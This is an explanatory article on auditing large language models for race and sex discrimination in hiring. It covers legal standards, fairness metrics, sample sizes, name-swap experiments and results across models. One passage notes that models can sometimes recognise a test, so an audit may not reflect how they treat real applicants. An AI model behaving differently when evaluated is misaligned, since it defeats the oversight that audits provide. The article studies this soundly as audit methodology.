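# Auditing large language models for discrimination in hiring and promotion, and choosing a point on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy

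## What counts as discrimination and what an audit can measure

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text, follows written instructions and answers in ordinary language. Employers use such models to score, rank and shortlist job applicants, and could use them to decide promotions. The law forbids employers to treat people worse because of race, sex, age and certain other traits, and people who share such a trait form a protected group. An audit here is a structured test of whether a decision-maker's choices differ between protected groups in a way that a stated standard forbids. Most of the difficulty comes from the standard, because courts and statisticians have produced several, and the same set of hiring decisions can pass one and fail another.

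Nobody has a firm count of the employers who use language models this way. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) repeat an estimate that roughly 90% of employers use some kind of AI tool to filter or rank candidates, though they qualify it with "allegedly". They guess that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models without modifying them, but say business secrecy makes this hard to check.

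### From an application to a decision

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, built a simple working example from real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. For each of 801 applicants, they gave a model the job requirements, the applicant's résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. They asked the model for a short prose summary of the applicant's qualifications, for ratings of experience, professionalism and fit, and finally for an overall hiring recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). As far as they knew, the district itself used no algorithm.

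Older hiring software had to learn from past applicants whom people had already rated. A language model needs only a description of the task, so employers can easily adopt one without anyone having checked its ratings.

A rating is one of several forms the output can take. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked models to assess the same applications in three ways: by scoring them from 1 to 5, by answering yes or no on shortlisting, and by ranking four candidates. Whatever the form, the employer needs a rule that turns the output into a decision, such as "interview everyone who scores 4 or more". Here, "screener" means the model, its instructions and that rule together. All three affect applicants, so an audit of the model alone can miss important effects of the instructions or the rule.

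### Treatment, impact and proxies

US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating a person differently "because of" a protected trait, a phrase from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII is the main federal statute and covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin; other statutes cover age and disability. Suppose a model scores a résumé 4 under a man's name and 3 under a woman's, with nothing else changed, and the employer interviews everyone who scores 4 or more. A woman with that résumé is denied an interview because of her sex.

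*What's in a Name?* (Haim, Salinas and Nyarko, 2024) describes disparate impact as the result of decisions and policies that do not depend on race or sex but still affect groups differently, without a sound justification. In the classic case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately shut out Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination.

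A modern disparate-impact claim has three steps, which the Justice Department describes in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that answer succeeds, the complainant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt, meaning another way of selecting people that serves the employer about as well with a smaller gap between groups. In the same opinion, the Justice Department argues for a much narrower reading of the doctrine, but the statute has not changed. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity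 Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, writes that the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

A proxy is an unprotected feature that correlates with a protected trait closely enough to stand in for it. A college's name can be a proxy. A screener that marks down graduates of women's colleges penalises women even if the application never mentions sex. Gaebler and colleagues blanked out college names in their test files because the name of a women's college or a historically Black college could reveal an applicant's sex or race.

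Removing proxies one at a time has little effect. When Gaebler and colleagues gave their models applications without names or pronouns, the gaps in selection between groups hardly changed, and the models could still infer race and sex accurately from what remained.

First names and surnames are also proxies, which leads to disagreement about what the most common kind of audit measures. In a name-swap experiment (a "correspondence experiment" in social science), the auditor submits applications that are identical except for a cue to race or sex, usually the name. Haim and colleagues argue that such a test does not directly measure disparate treatment, because the auditor varies the name rather than race itself, so any difference in the answers is the effect of something correlated with race. In their view, that difference may amount to disparate impact, and someone still has to ask whether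 it is justified. Vohra and Ravikiran give some support to this concern by noting that names also suggest social class, which their design cannot separate from race.

On the other side, when Gaebler and colleagues asked models to state the race and sex of the applicants in their altered files, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases, so the models were at least detecting the cue. It is also hard to think of an ordinary job for which a name is a qualification, so a difference in scores based on names would usually be hard to justify. Most of the dispute is about which legal category the finding belongs in, but a screener that scores identical résumés differently by name has a problem in either category.

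### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Disparate impact starts from counting. A group's selection rate is the number of its members whom the screener selects divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the group that does best:

impact ratio of group B = selection rate of B ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a screener passes 50% of men and 45% of women to interview, the women's impact ratio is 0.9.

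The four-fifths rule sets a rough threshold for this number. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact, and a higher rate generally does not (EEOC, 2024). A smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct has discouraged members of one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive has made a group's applicants unlike its usual ones. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines, but withdrawal would not remove the statutory claim.

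Even under the guidelines, a ratio that crosses the line only triggers further inquiry. The guidelines treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, which roughly means producing evidence that it predicts or measures job performance.

The four-fifths rule is also a crude trigger. An impact ratio of 0.8 can mean selection rates of 4% and 5%, a gap of one percentage point, or rates of 60% and 75%, a gap of fifteen. The ratio also changes with the employer's cutoff. Gaebler and colleagues applied three cutoffs to the same set of model scores. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants, and women more often than men. With the cutoff at 4, White applicants passed more often, and men and women passed at nearly the same rate. With the cutoff at 3, all the groups passed at similar rates. Their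 numbers were too small for precise estimates, so some of these differences may be noise. But the model was the same in all three cases, so an auditor who reported only one cutoff would have reached a different conclusion depending on which one it was.

### Three statistical standards

Statisticians have proposed many definitions of fairness for automated decisions, but three are enough to follow most of the argument about hiring. In these definitions, G is the applicant's group, Q is 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not, S is the model's score, and D is 1 if the screener selects the applicant. P(x | y) is the probability of x among the people for whom y is true.

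**Equal selection rates.** The screener selects the same share of applicants from every group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The impact ratio is based on this standard and equals 1 when the standard is met exactly. The standard does not take qualifications into account. The four-fifths rule is a looser version that allows some difference in selection rates.

**Equal opportunity.** The screener selects qualified people at the same rate in every group:

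P(D = 1 | Q = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Q = 1, G = B)

Equal opportunity requires that a qualified woman and a qualified man have the same chance of an interview. It does not cover unqualified applicants, so a screener could meet the standard while letting through far more unqualified people from one group than from the other.

**Equal meaning of a score.** Among people with a given score, the same share is qualified in every group:

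P(Q = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Q = 1 | S = s, G = B) for every score s

Statisticians usually call this calibration within groups. Suppose that 70% of the men who score 4 can do the job, but only 50% of the women who score 4 can. A 4 then overstates the women's qualifications relative to the men's, and an employer who learns this has a reason to discount all the women's scores, even those that were deserved. If the percentages are reversed, the scores understate the women's qualifications, and an employer who applies one cutoff to everybody passes over better-qualified women.

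A screener meets equal opportunity if the same share of qualified people gets through in every group. Its scores have equal meaning if people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. The two criteria are easy to confuse, and a screener can meet either without the other.

### One pool of 200 applicants

In a hypothetical applicant pool, 50 of the 100 applicants from group A are qualified for the job, and 30 of the 100 from group B are. The employer has 80 interviews to give. A screener that never makes a mistake would select exactly the 80 qualified people.

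The selection rate is 50/100 = 0.5 in group A and 30/100 = 0.3 in group B. The impact ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, well below four-fifths. Small numbers do not excuse it either. With 100 people in each group, a gap of 20 percentage points is about 2.9 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce if the two groups had the same underlying rate. (With ten applicants in each group, and five and three selected, the ratio would again be 0.6 but the gap would be only about 0.9 standard errors.)

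Yet the screener gave an interview to every qualified applicant and to no unqualified ones. It satisfies equal opportunity because it selected all the qualified applicants in both groups. It also satisfies equal meaning, since everyone it selected was qualified, whichever group they belonged to.

The employer could insist on equal selection rates and interview 40 people from each group. The best way to do that is to take all 30 qualified B applicants, add ten unqualified ones, and leave out ten of the qualified A applicants.

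| | The 80 qualified applicants | 40 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A and B | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qualified applicants who get an interview, A and B | 100% and 100% | 80% and 100% |
| Interviewees who are qualified, A and B | 100% and 100% | 100% and 75% |

The impact ratio is now perfect, but the other two standards fail, because ten unqualified people from group B get interviews in place of ten qualified people from group A. No other choice of 80 people would meet all three standards, since the groups contain different shares of qualified people and the screener already makes no mistakes. A real screener does make mistakes, which make the choice harder on the same pool.

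Whether the perfect screener is discriminatory depends on the standard. It falls far short of equal selection rates but fully satisfies equal opportunity. Under the guidelines, it would be flagged and then probably cleared, because selecting all the qualified people and nobody else is about the strongest evidence of validity an employer could offer. The diploma rule in *Griggs* also fell more heavily on one group, but it differs from the perfect screener in its relation to the job, which the ratio of selection rates does not measure.

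The ratio also depends on who applies. Suppose that 50 of the unqualified B applicants had not applied. The perfect screener would select the same 80 people, but B's selection rate would now be 30/50 = 0.6. Group B would have the highest rate, so group A's impact ratio would be 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and the selections would pass the four-fifths rule.

The perfect screener's result is not necessarily a good one. The gap between 50 qualified people in one group and 30 in the other may result from unequal schooling or from where the employer advertised. Someone who thinks hiring should make up for that has a reason to prefer equal selection rates. Whether hiring should do so depends on what employers owe people, which no property of the screener can settle.

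### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor can ask whether groups end up with equal outcomes, whether the trait itself changes the decision, and whether the screener treats equally qualified people alike. These questions can have different answers, as the perfect screener shows, and answering them requires quite different evidence.

Equal outcomes are the easiest to check, because the auditor needs to know only who applied, who got through and which group each person belongs to. But these counts do not show why outcomes differ. When women in the Texas pool got the top score more often than men, Gaebler and colleagues could not tell from the counts whether the model favoured women or the women who had applied were better qualified.

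An auditor runs an experiment to find out whether the trait changes the decision. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes one with 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The candidates in each pair have the same education, employment history, age and gender, and only their names differ, one suggesting a Black candidate and the other a White one. The auditor doesn't need to know how good the candidates are, because the two in each pair are equally good by construction.

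A model can pass every name-swap experiment and still penalise people for other parts of their application that correlate with race or sex. Gaebler and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that removes names and pronouns before scoring applicants. It would pass correctly, because names and pronouns could not affect its scores.

That leaves the treatment of equally qualified people, which is closest to what most people mean by fair hiring and by far the hardest to measure. The relevant measure is the qualification-conditional gap, which is the difference in selection rates between groups among people with the same job-relevant qualifications. In the pool of 200, this gap is zero for the perfect screener. When the employer interviews 40 people from each group, the gap among qualified people is 20 percentage points, to group A's disadvantage. These gaps are easy to calculate only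 because the example specifies who is qualified.

Real employers have no such list. Castleman and colleagues point out that past hiring decisions are a poor substitute, since the people who made them may have judged badly or been biased. They propose a definition that avoids human ratings. It divides everything in an application into attributes that matter for the job and attributes that do not, such as names and demographic traits. Two candidates are equally qualified if they have exactly the same relevant attributes. One candidate is better qualified than another if they have all of the other's relevant attributes and at least one more.

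The definition is exact, and an auditor can build test résumés to fit it, but it does not cover most of the comparisons a recruiter faces. If one nurse has a specialist licence and another has five more years on the ward, the definition does not rank them, because each has something the other lacks. Somebody has to decide how many years the licence is worth, and the size of the gap that an audit finds will depend partly on that decision.

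## How auditing one model differs from auditing many human decision-makers

An auditor can switch the names on two job applications and run a model on them again as often as the budget allows, but a recruiter who has already seen the applications can't give a fresh answer. A recruiter who picks the nurse with five more years on the ward over the nurse with the licence may have weighed the two fairly, or may have preferred one nurse's name and found a reason afterwards, and the auditor can't rerun the decision to find out. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues from this difference that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm decides, so long as the law makes firms keep the right records.

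### Why it is hard to prove that a person discriminated

A court has to find out how and why an employer chose whom to hire, because a gap in hiring does not prove disparate treatment. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a real estate company that has hired fewer women than men. A rejected woman points out that she has more schooling than the men who were hired. The company answers that it gives more weight to work experience, and that the men have more of it. Her lawyers call this a pretext. The company has no written formula, because its managers form an overall impression of who would be the "best worker".

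Questioning the managers helps only if they are honest and know their own reasons. Psychologists have good evidence that people often don't know their own reasons. In experiments by Latané and Darley in the 1960s, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, but they insisted that the others had made no difference, however the researchers asked.

The lawyers could try to reconstruct the managers' rule from past decisions, but they would soon have too few similar applicants to compare. If a firm has made ten hires in five years and twenty qualifications might matter, hardly any two applicants match. Comparing how well people performed at work is no easier, because even a cashier could be judged by punctuality, total sales, whether the till balances or whether customers come back.

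The same standard can apply to people and machines, but the evidence an auditor can get about them differs. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that would flag either kind of decision-maker for favouring one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the intent.

### What an auditor can examine in an algorithm

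Kleinberg and colleagues consider algorithms trained on a firm's records of past employees, including some measure of how each one performed. A training program finds the combination of features that best predicts that measure and produces a second program, which scores new applicants.

People choose which outcome to predict, which information to supply, and how to train the scoring program, including which past cases to use. The program then follows more or less mechanically from these choices. The paper's appendix shows that any discrimination in the scoring divides completely into contributions from these three choices. Any remaining gap reflects differences between the groups themselves, which may well be unjust but did not start with the algorithm.

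An auditor with access to the records can test each choice without understanding the code. If the real estate company trained its algorithm to predict first-year sales, an expert witness could retrain it to predict sales over two years. The company would struggle to defend its original choice if the gap between men and women closed and total sales hardly changed. The auditor might also find that the firm had collected rankings of four-year colleges but not of two-year colleges, which Black students attend at relatively higher rates. An outsider can repeat the training from the same data, and much better predictions would suggest that somebody had trained the algorithm carelessly or tampered with the result. The auditor can also change one feature of one applicant and run the scoring program again.

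Trade-offs become visible for the same reason. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated college admissions with records of 4,274 White and 469 Black students, admitting the half with the best predicted grades and varying the share of Black students. Among classes in which 14% of admitted students went on to earn a grade average below 2.75, the class was 7% Black when the algorithm had no information about race and 19% Black when it did. The shares differed because high-school results predicted college performance differently in the two groups. (Whether an institution may lawfully use race this way is a separate question.) An admissions committee also makes trade-offs like this, but nobody can determine them from its discussions. Kleinberg and colleagues are clear that the numbers do not settle which class is preferable.

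All of this depends on the training data and both programs being "fixed, stored objects". Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules on record-keeping, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) repeat the argument in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* and similarly say that the benefit depends on changes to legal and regulatory systems.

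### What field experiments on employers can show

Researchers also run name-swap experiments on human recruiters. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 fictitious applications to entry-level vacancies at 108 very large companies. They aimed to cover 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county, and to send four pairs of applications to each vacancy. Each pair had one distinctively White name and one distinctively Black name. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap of about 2.1 percentage points is 9% of the Black contact rate, a smaller gap than most earlier American experiments found.

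The racial gap varied widely across companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points after an adjustment for chance. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but the gap between them varied even more, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Kline and colleagues concluded with reasonable confidence that 23 of the companies discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about roughly one of them. A follow-up paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), graded 97 of the employers by name.

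Even one of these 23 companies has many decision-makers. Kline and colleagues estimate that discrimination against Black names occurred in at least 20% of the jobs there, which is consistent with many recruiters treating the names alike. The racial gap was much smaller at companies where calls to applicants came from the same few phone numbers, which suggests that central control of hiring matters.

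Most field experiments reach each employer only a few times. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) analyse 36,880 applications that they sent in 2016 and 2017 to 9,220 openings at 4,969 firms. With fewer than two openings per firm on average, the results describe kinds of job but reveal little about any one employer. The callback rate for Black men was 5.1 percentage points lower than for otherwise identical White men in management jobs, and 1.7 points lower in office and administrative jobs. Across occupations, the gaps were larger where employers had to rely more on subjective judgment.

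Braun and colleagues also gave some applicants extra credentials at random, such as a sales internship. Two of these credentials narrowed the gap between White men and everyone else by about four points in jobs with clearer criteria, but did not narrow it in jobs that left more to judgment. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' view that bias does the most damage in unstructured decisions, though the two kinds of job differ in other ways that could explain the result.

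### How many applications an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a gap of 2.12 percentage points, about what Kline and colleagues found. The usual convention is a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning that it raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap and finds a real gap of that size 80% of the time. If the auditor sends separate, unrelated applications for each group, the number needed per group is approximately

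n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

where p is the callback rate and δ is the gap. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. With p = 0.25 and δ = 0.0212, n is about 6,500, or 13,000 applications in all.

If one model gets both versions of every application, the auditor can compare the two decisions directly. The number of pairs needed is then approximately

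n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) ÷ δ²

where d is the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ. In an audit of 14 language models, which the next section describes, d was 5.8%. That gives about 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 applications.

The saving comes entirely from a smaller d. Two unrelated applications that each have a 25% chance of a callback get different decisions 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the time by chance alone. If d is 37.5%, the second formula also gives about 6,500. Swapping the name on a single application removes most of that noise.

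The disadvantage of auditing employers is not quite as large as these two figures suggest, because a field experiment can use pairs too. Kline and colleagues put one Black and one White name in every pair but assigned sex to each application independently. Their standard error, a measure of statistical noise, was 0.17 percentage points for the race gap and 0.30 for the sex gap. Pairing therefore improved precision about as much as tripling the number of applications would have.

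| Design | Share of pairs with different decisions | Needed to detect a 2.12-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate applications | 37.5% | 6,500 per group |
| Pairs sent to many employers, at the precision of Kline and colleagues | about 12% (implied by their standard error) | 2,100 pairs |
| Pairs given to one model | 5.8% | 1,000 pairs |

So the model's advantage over a well-designed field experiment is closer to two to one than to six to one. A bigger advantage is that the auditor of a model can always run more pairs, even another thousand the same day, and every pair tests the same screener. A company has a limited number of suitable vacancies. Kline and colleagues planned at most 500 pairs for any company, which would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 4.3 points, twice the average. They could pick out 23 companies only because some had large gaps and because the results from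 all 108 helped them to interpret each one.

Randomness in the model's answers reduces the benefit of pairing. Many language models sometimes give different ratings when shown the same file twice. If the ratings were random enough, d would rise back towards 37.5% and the benefit would disappear. The auditor can turn the randomness down or average several answers to each file, but if the employer doesn't do the same, the audit will have tested a more consistent screener than the one applicants face.

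### What counts as one decision-maker

Kleinberg and colleagues say that other kinds of algorithm need their own analysis. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) extend the optimistic case to language models. They argue that even a model with some randomness draws its answers from a fixed distribution, so its pattern of answers across many applicants is stable enough to test. Nobody fully understands how the model works, but that doesn't matter for this purpose because a disparate-impact claim starts from outcomes.

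In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court found no common practice behind 1.5 million claims because thousands of managers had used their own discretion. By contrast, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against a maker of hiring software, a federal court in 2025 described the company's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy" and gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action. The court did not decide whether the system discriminates.

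Kim and Eisler are right that an auditor can measure a language model's gap without examining its internals. Finding out where the gap comes from is much harder, and here the argument of Kleinberg and colleagues is much weaker. The developer of a general-purpose model trained it to continue text and then, in post-training, to give answers that people or other models rated well, not to predict an outcome such as first-year sales. The employer usually has no access to the training data, which would not contain a column for job performance anyway. The auditor cannot retrain the model on a different outcome to see whether the gap closes, and so cannot neatly trace the gap to the three human choices in Kleinberg and colleagues' argument.

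Kleinberg and colleagues also warn that an algorithm trained to predict human judgments, such as past hiring decisions, will reproduce the bias in them. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, so this warning seems to apply to them at least as well as the claim that an algorithm has no preferences of its own.

The employer's instructions can only partly replace a stated objective. An auditor could change "rate this applicant's fit" to "predict this applicant's first-year sales" and rerun the test to see whether the gap depends on the wording. But the model may not be predicting sales at all, even if it responds to the second instruction with a number. To find out, someone would have to compare its numbers with the first-year sales of people the firm later hired.

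Instructions cause another problem because they are part of the screener. If a thousand employers use the same model but each writes its own instructions, the result may be less like a single policy and more like the separate decisions of Wal-Mart's managers. How much less depends on how much the gap changes with the instructions. An auditor can measure this the way Kline and colleagues did for companies, by sampling the instructions in use, estimating the gap under each, and reporting the spread as well as the average. An average gap of zero across instructions would be as uninformative as the zero average for sex across the 108 companies.

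Developers also update and withdraw models, sometimes within months, and an auditor cannot test a version that no longer runs. Kleinberg and colleagues excluded fast-changing systems such as web search from their argument for a similar reason. An employer that relies on a hosted model can't save a copy of it, though it can save its instructions to the model, the applications and the model's answers.

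A person may overrule the model's recommendation. Suppose a screener passes 50 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, and recruiters then remove 5 people from one group and 15 from the other. The screener's impact ratio is 1, but the whole process has a ratio of 35/45, or 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that with proper records, an auditor can see which recommendations people overrode. That is more than anyone can see in a purely human process, but the reasons for the overrides are just as hard to determine.

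"One decision-maker" therefore means one fixed configuration of the screener, including the model's version and settings. An audit certificate covers that configuration and the kinds of applicants in the test. It applies to real applicants only if the model treats them as it treated the test files, which is uncertain because models can sometimes recognise a test. It does not cover the next version, a rewritten prompt or the decisions recruiters make after the screening. The certificate should also give a margin of error. Suppose the two decisions differ in 5.8% of 1,000 pairs but favour each group equally often. The measured gap is zero, but the 95% margin is about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the audit could easily have missed a one-point gap.

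Outsiders often can't meet these conditions. Kim and Eisler point out that rejected applicants may not know that an algorithm was involved, let alone which one, and that they see only their own result. An outside researcher can test the public model with invented instructions, which may differ from the employer's. Kim and Eisler want the law to allow testing with fictitious applicants, require employers to report outcomes by group, and let regulators demand aggregate results.

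### Cheaper audits and shared audits

If each certificate covers one configuration, auditors will have to repeat their tests often, so the number of queries matters. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces this number by choosing each query based on the answers so far. The method trains two small stand-in models that both closely match the answers already collected. One makes the gap between groups as large as those answers allow, and the other makes it as small as they allow. The auditor then queries the real model on the cases where the stand-ins differ most, and repeats the process until the largest and smallest possible gaps are close together.

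The gap here is the difference between two groups in ranking accuracy, which is how often the model scores a random correct case above a random incorrect one. Hartmann and colleagues tested the method on a toxic-comment detector, in which they had planted a large bias, and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which judged people's occupations from short biographies. They compared the method with ordinary sampling balanced across groups.

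| Test | Allowed error | Queries with ordinary sampling | Queries with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 |
| Toxic comments | 0.05 | 452 | 80 |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 212 | 148 |

The most impressive saving, a factor of 41, comes from the planted bias. For the biographies, which are closer to hiring, the saving is about fivefold at the stricter setting. The looser setting is of little use for them because it allows an error larger than the real gap, which was only 0.02 to 0.045. The method also needs the right answer for every case in its pool of roughly 50,000. It is easy enough to find out people's occupations, but not who would have been a good hire.

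Auditors can also share the work. Employers hold realistic applications but can't share them freely, and each employer's applicants may be unusual. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) have each auditor query the model privately and share only four counts, which are the number of people tested in each of two groups and the number in each group who got a positive decision. The auditors add up the counts and calculate one gap in selection rates. This divides the queries among the auditors without reducing the total, and the combined estimate varies much less than the estimates of auditors working alone. In a simulation with 20 auditors whose data differed sharply, the separate estimates were almost useless because the middle 90% of them spanned 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1.

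Adding up hiring counts across employers can produce a gap between groups even when no single employer has one. Suppose one employer has 100 applicants from group A and 10 from group B and shortlists half of each, while another has 10 from A and 100 from B and shortlists a tenth of each. Neither employer has a gap, but together they shortlist 51 of 110 A applicants and 15 of 110 B applicants, a gap of 33 percentage points. Biswas and colleagues treat the combined figure as the true one, which is correct if the goal is equal selection rates across everyone the model serves. The separate figures are better for checking whether the model treats A and B applicants to the same job alike, so auditors of hiring would want to add up counts only within similar jobs.

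Sharing also lets dishonest auditors distort the result. In one of the simulations, two among 22 were enough to make a biased model look fair by reporting invented counts. Biswas and colleagues propose a defence that limits each auditor to a fixed number of queries per round and gives less weight to anyone whose counts don't fit their own earlier reports. Against an attacker who adjusts the false counts every round, it cut the error by up to 78% on average compared with no defence. Even with 49% of the auditors dishonest, no moderately or severely biased model passed as fair, although verdicts on nearly fair models remained easier to manipulate. The simulations assume that the dishonest auditors work with the model's provider but not with one another, but a provider that can recruit several auditors could presumably also get them to coordinate.

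## Experiments that change only the applicant's name

The simplest experiment on a screener is to give it one application twice, under two different names, and see whether the decision changes. Such field experiments on human recruiters usually find a preference for White applicants. Most of the recent experiments on language models find a slight preference for Black applicants, and for women over men. Nobody can yet explain these preferences with much confidence, because the results have too many exceptions.

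### Building the pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan created four pairs of fictional candidates for each of about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs. They gave the candidates schools and past employers that suited the job's location and industry. They took the names, the only difference within a pair, from lists that economists had already used to test human employers. To test for sex discrimination, they compared men with women of the same race, which gave 48,048 pairs.

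Invented candidates are easy to create, but real applications are messier and closer to what a screener will process in use. Gaebler and colleagues, who set out the method for language models in 2024, started from the 801 real applications to the Texas school district. They made eight versions of each, with a man and a woman from each of four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White), and changed the name, title and pronouns throughout the résumé and interview transcript. They also removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband, and replaced the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities chosen at random.

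An auditor needs several names for each group, because with only one or two, the effect of the group can't be separated from the effect of a particular name. Gaebler and colleagues took 100,000 names from North Carolina's public voter file, trained a statistical model to predict race and sex from a name, and kept the twenty names that most strongly signaled each group. When they later allowed each name to have its own effect, the differences between groups hardly changed.

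The auditor should also check that the model detects the cue. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked four models to identify the race of applicants in files they had built. The models identified Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab applicants as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but White applicants only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing Black and White applicants in those files therefore partly means comparing applicants whose race is obvious with applicants whose race is unclear.

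Adding a name to an application can change its score whatever group the name suggests, so an application with no name is not a neutral baseline. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one of Google's Gemini models scored an underqualified candidate lower with Black, Hispanic and White names alike than with no name. One of Anthropic's Claude models scored two stronger résumés higher with all three kinds of name. An auditor who compared only the Black names with the nameless version would have concluded that the Gemini model was biased against Black candidates and the Claude model was biased in their favor, and both conclusions would probably have been wrong.

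The last step is to choose the question and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Gao, Jiang and Yan told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the candidate should get a phone interview. They set the temperature to zero. Gaebler and colleagues left the temperature at the default, and found in early trials that a model's rating of the same applicant varied by around half a point on the five-point scale.

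### Testing whether a gap could be chance

When the answers are yes or no, only the pairs with different decisions contain information about the gap. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the oldest model that Gao, Jiang and Yan tested, made the same decision about both candidates in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. The other 1,396 divide as follows:

| Decision | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Yes to the White name, no to the Black name | b = 953 |
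| Yes to the Black name, no to the White name | c = 443 |

The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

McNemar's test measures how surprising this split would be if the race suggested by the name made no difference. Each of the 1,396 pairs would then be like a coin toss, and about 698 should go each way. The test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 185.6

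Subtracting 1 corrects slightly for the fact that counts are whole numbers. By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in 5% of tests and 10.83 in 0.1%, so a value of 185.6 practically rules out chance.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but each job posting appears in four pairs. Gao, Jiang and Yan therefore also resampled whole postings, and got a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

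McNemar's test does not measure the size of a gap. If the same 1,396 disagreements had turned up among a million pairs, χ² would still be 185.6, but the gap would be only 0.05 points. Here the gap looks smaller when one compares pass rates than when one compares rejection rates. GPT-3.5 passed 91% of all candidates, or about 92% of those with White names and 90% of those with Black names. The impact ratio is roughly 0.98, well above the four-fifths threshold. But the model rejected about 10% of candidates with Black names and 8% of those with White names, so candidates with Black names were about a quarter more likely to be rejected. An employer with few interviews to give would also need a much stricter screener, and the gap could be quite different at a stricter cutoff.

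### A reversal after 2023

Gao, Jiang and Yan ran the same test on 13 newer models. In the table, positive gaps favour White names or men, negative gaps favour Black names or women, and "n.s." means the 95% interval includes zero. The release years come from the paper, except for Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out in 2025, not 2024 as the paper says.

| Model | Year | Candidates passed (race test) | Race gap, points | Sex gap, points |
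|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
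| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
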